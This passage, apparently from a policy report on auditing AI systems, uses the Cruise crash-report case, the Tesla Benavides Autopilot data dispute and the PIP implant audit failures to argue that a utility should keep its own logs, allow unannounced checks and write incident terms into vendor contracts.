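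In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise's recording system had worked. If the company had been required to send regulators the complete file and a written description of the car's movements, a bad connection and an awkward silence would not have mattered. A tamper-evident log with an outside witness would let a regulator confirm that it had received the whole record, but only if the regulator had asked for the record.

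### The crash data Tesla could not find

In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued. They wanted the data the car had recorded around the crash, which could show what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it could not find this data. Years later, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's own computer, along with evidence that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found the copy on its servers. It said it had made mistakes but had not deliberately hidden anything.

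In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put a third of the blame on the company and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs got the record because the car's computer still existed and an expert could examine it. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had little evidence to dispute the company's statement that it had no data. The verdict does not establish why Tesla failed to find the file for so long. It also can't show how often other crash data has gone missing, since few families can afford years of litigation and a forensic expert.

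### The implants that passed their audits

An outside auditor with regular access can also miss a failure for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French health inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

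TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body, the type of organisation that the EU AI Act relies on to assess AI in some regulated products. It examined PIP's design documents and quality system, and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and its paperwork before the auditors arrived.

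One of the patients sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

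The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Problems can still arise between visits, but a company can no longer be sure it will have time to remove incriminating material before an inspection.

PIP's auditor mainly checked documents that the manufacturer had prepared for it. That weakness applies to honest mistakes, which most faults in AI systems will be, as well as to deliberate fraud like PIP's. An auditor of a cloud-based AI system could look for records that the vendor keeps for other reasons, such as billing. If the log at Eastmere contains 52,560 recommendations for the year but the vendor billed for 61,000, someone should explain the difference. The auditor could also ask, without notice, to see the running software and check that it is the version in the documents.

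### How outsiders got the records

In all five cases, the company whose product had failed held the best evidence, and what outsiders learned depended on how they could get it. French inspectors could enter PIP's factory, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. The Benavides family had the wrecked car and could seek evidence through a court. METR and Redwood were given access by invitation, while Services Australia relied on an email.

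A utility can strengthen its position before a failure. The survival of the Tesla data shows why Eastmere should keep its own copy of the event log on site. Its contract could require the vendor to report any incident within 72 hours to a named contact who can be reached by phone, and to preserve the model version involved so that an investigator can run it. The contract should also let Eastmere or its regulator choose the investigator and the questions. A vendor is more likely to accept these terms before the sale than after an incident in which 200,000 people are told not to drink the water.
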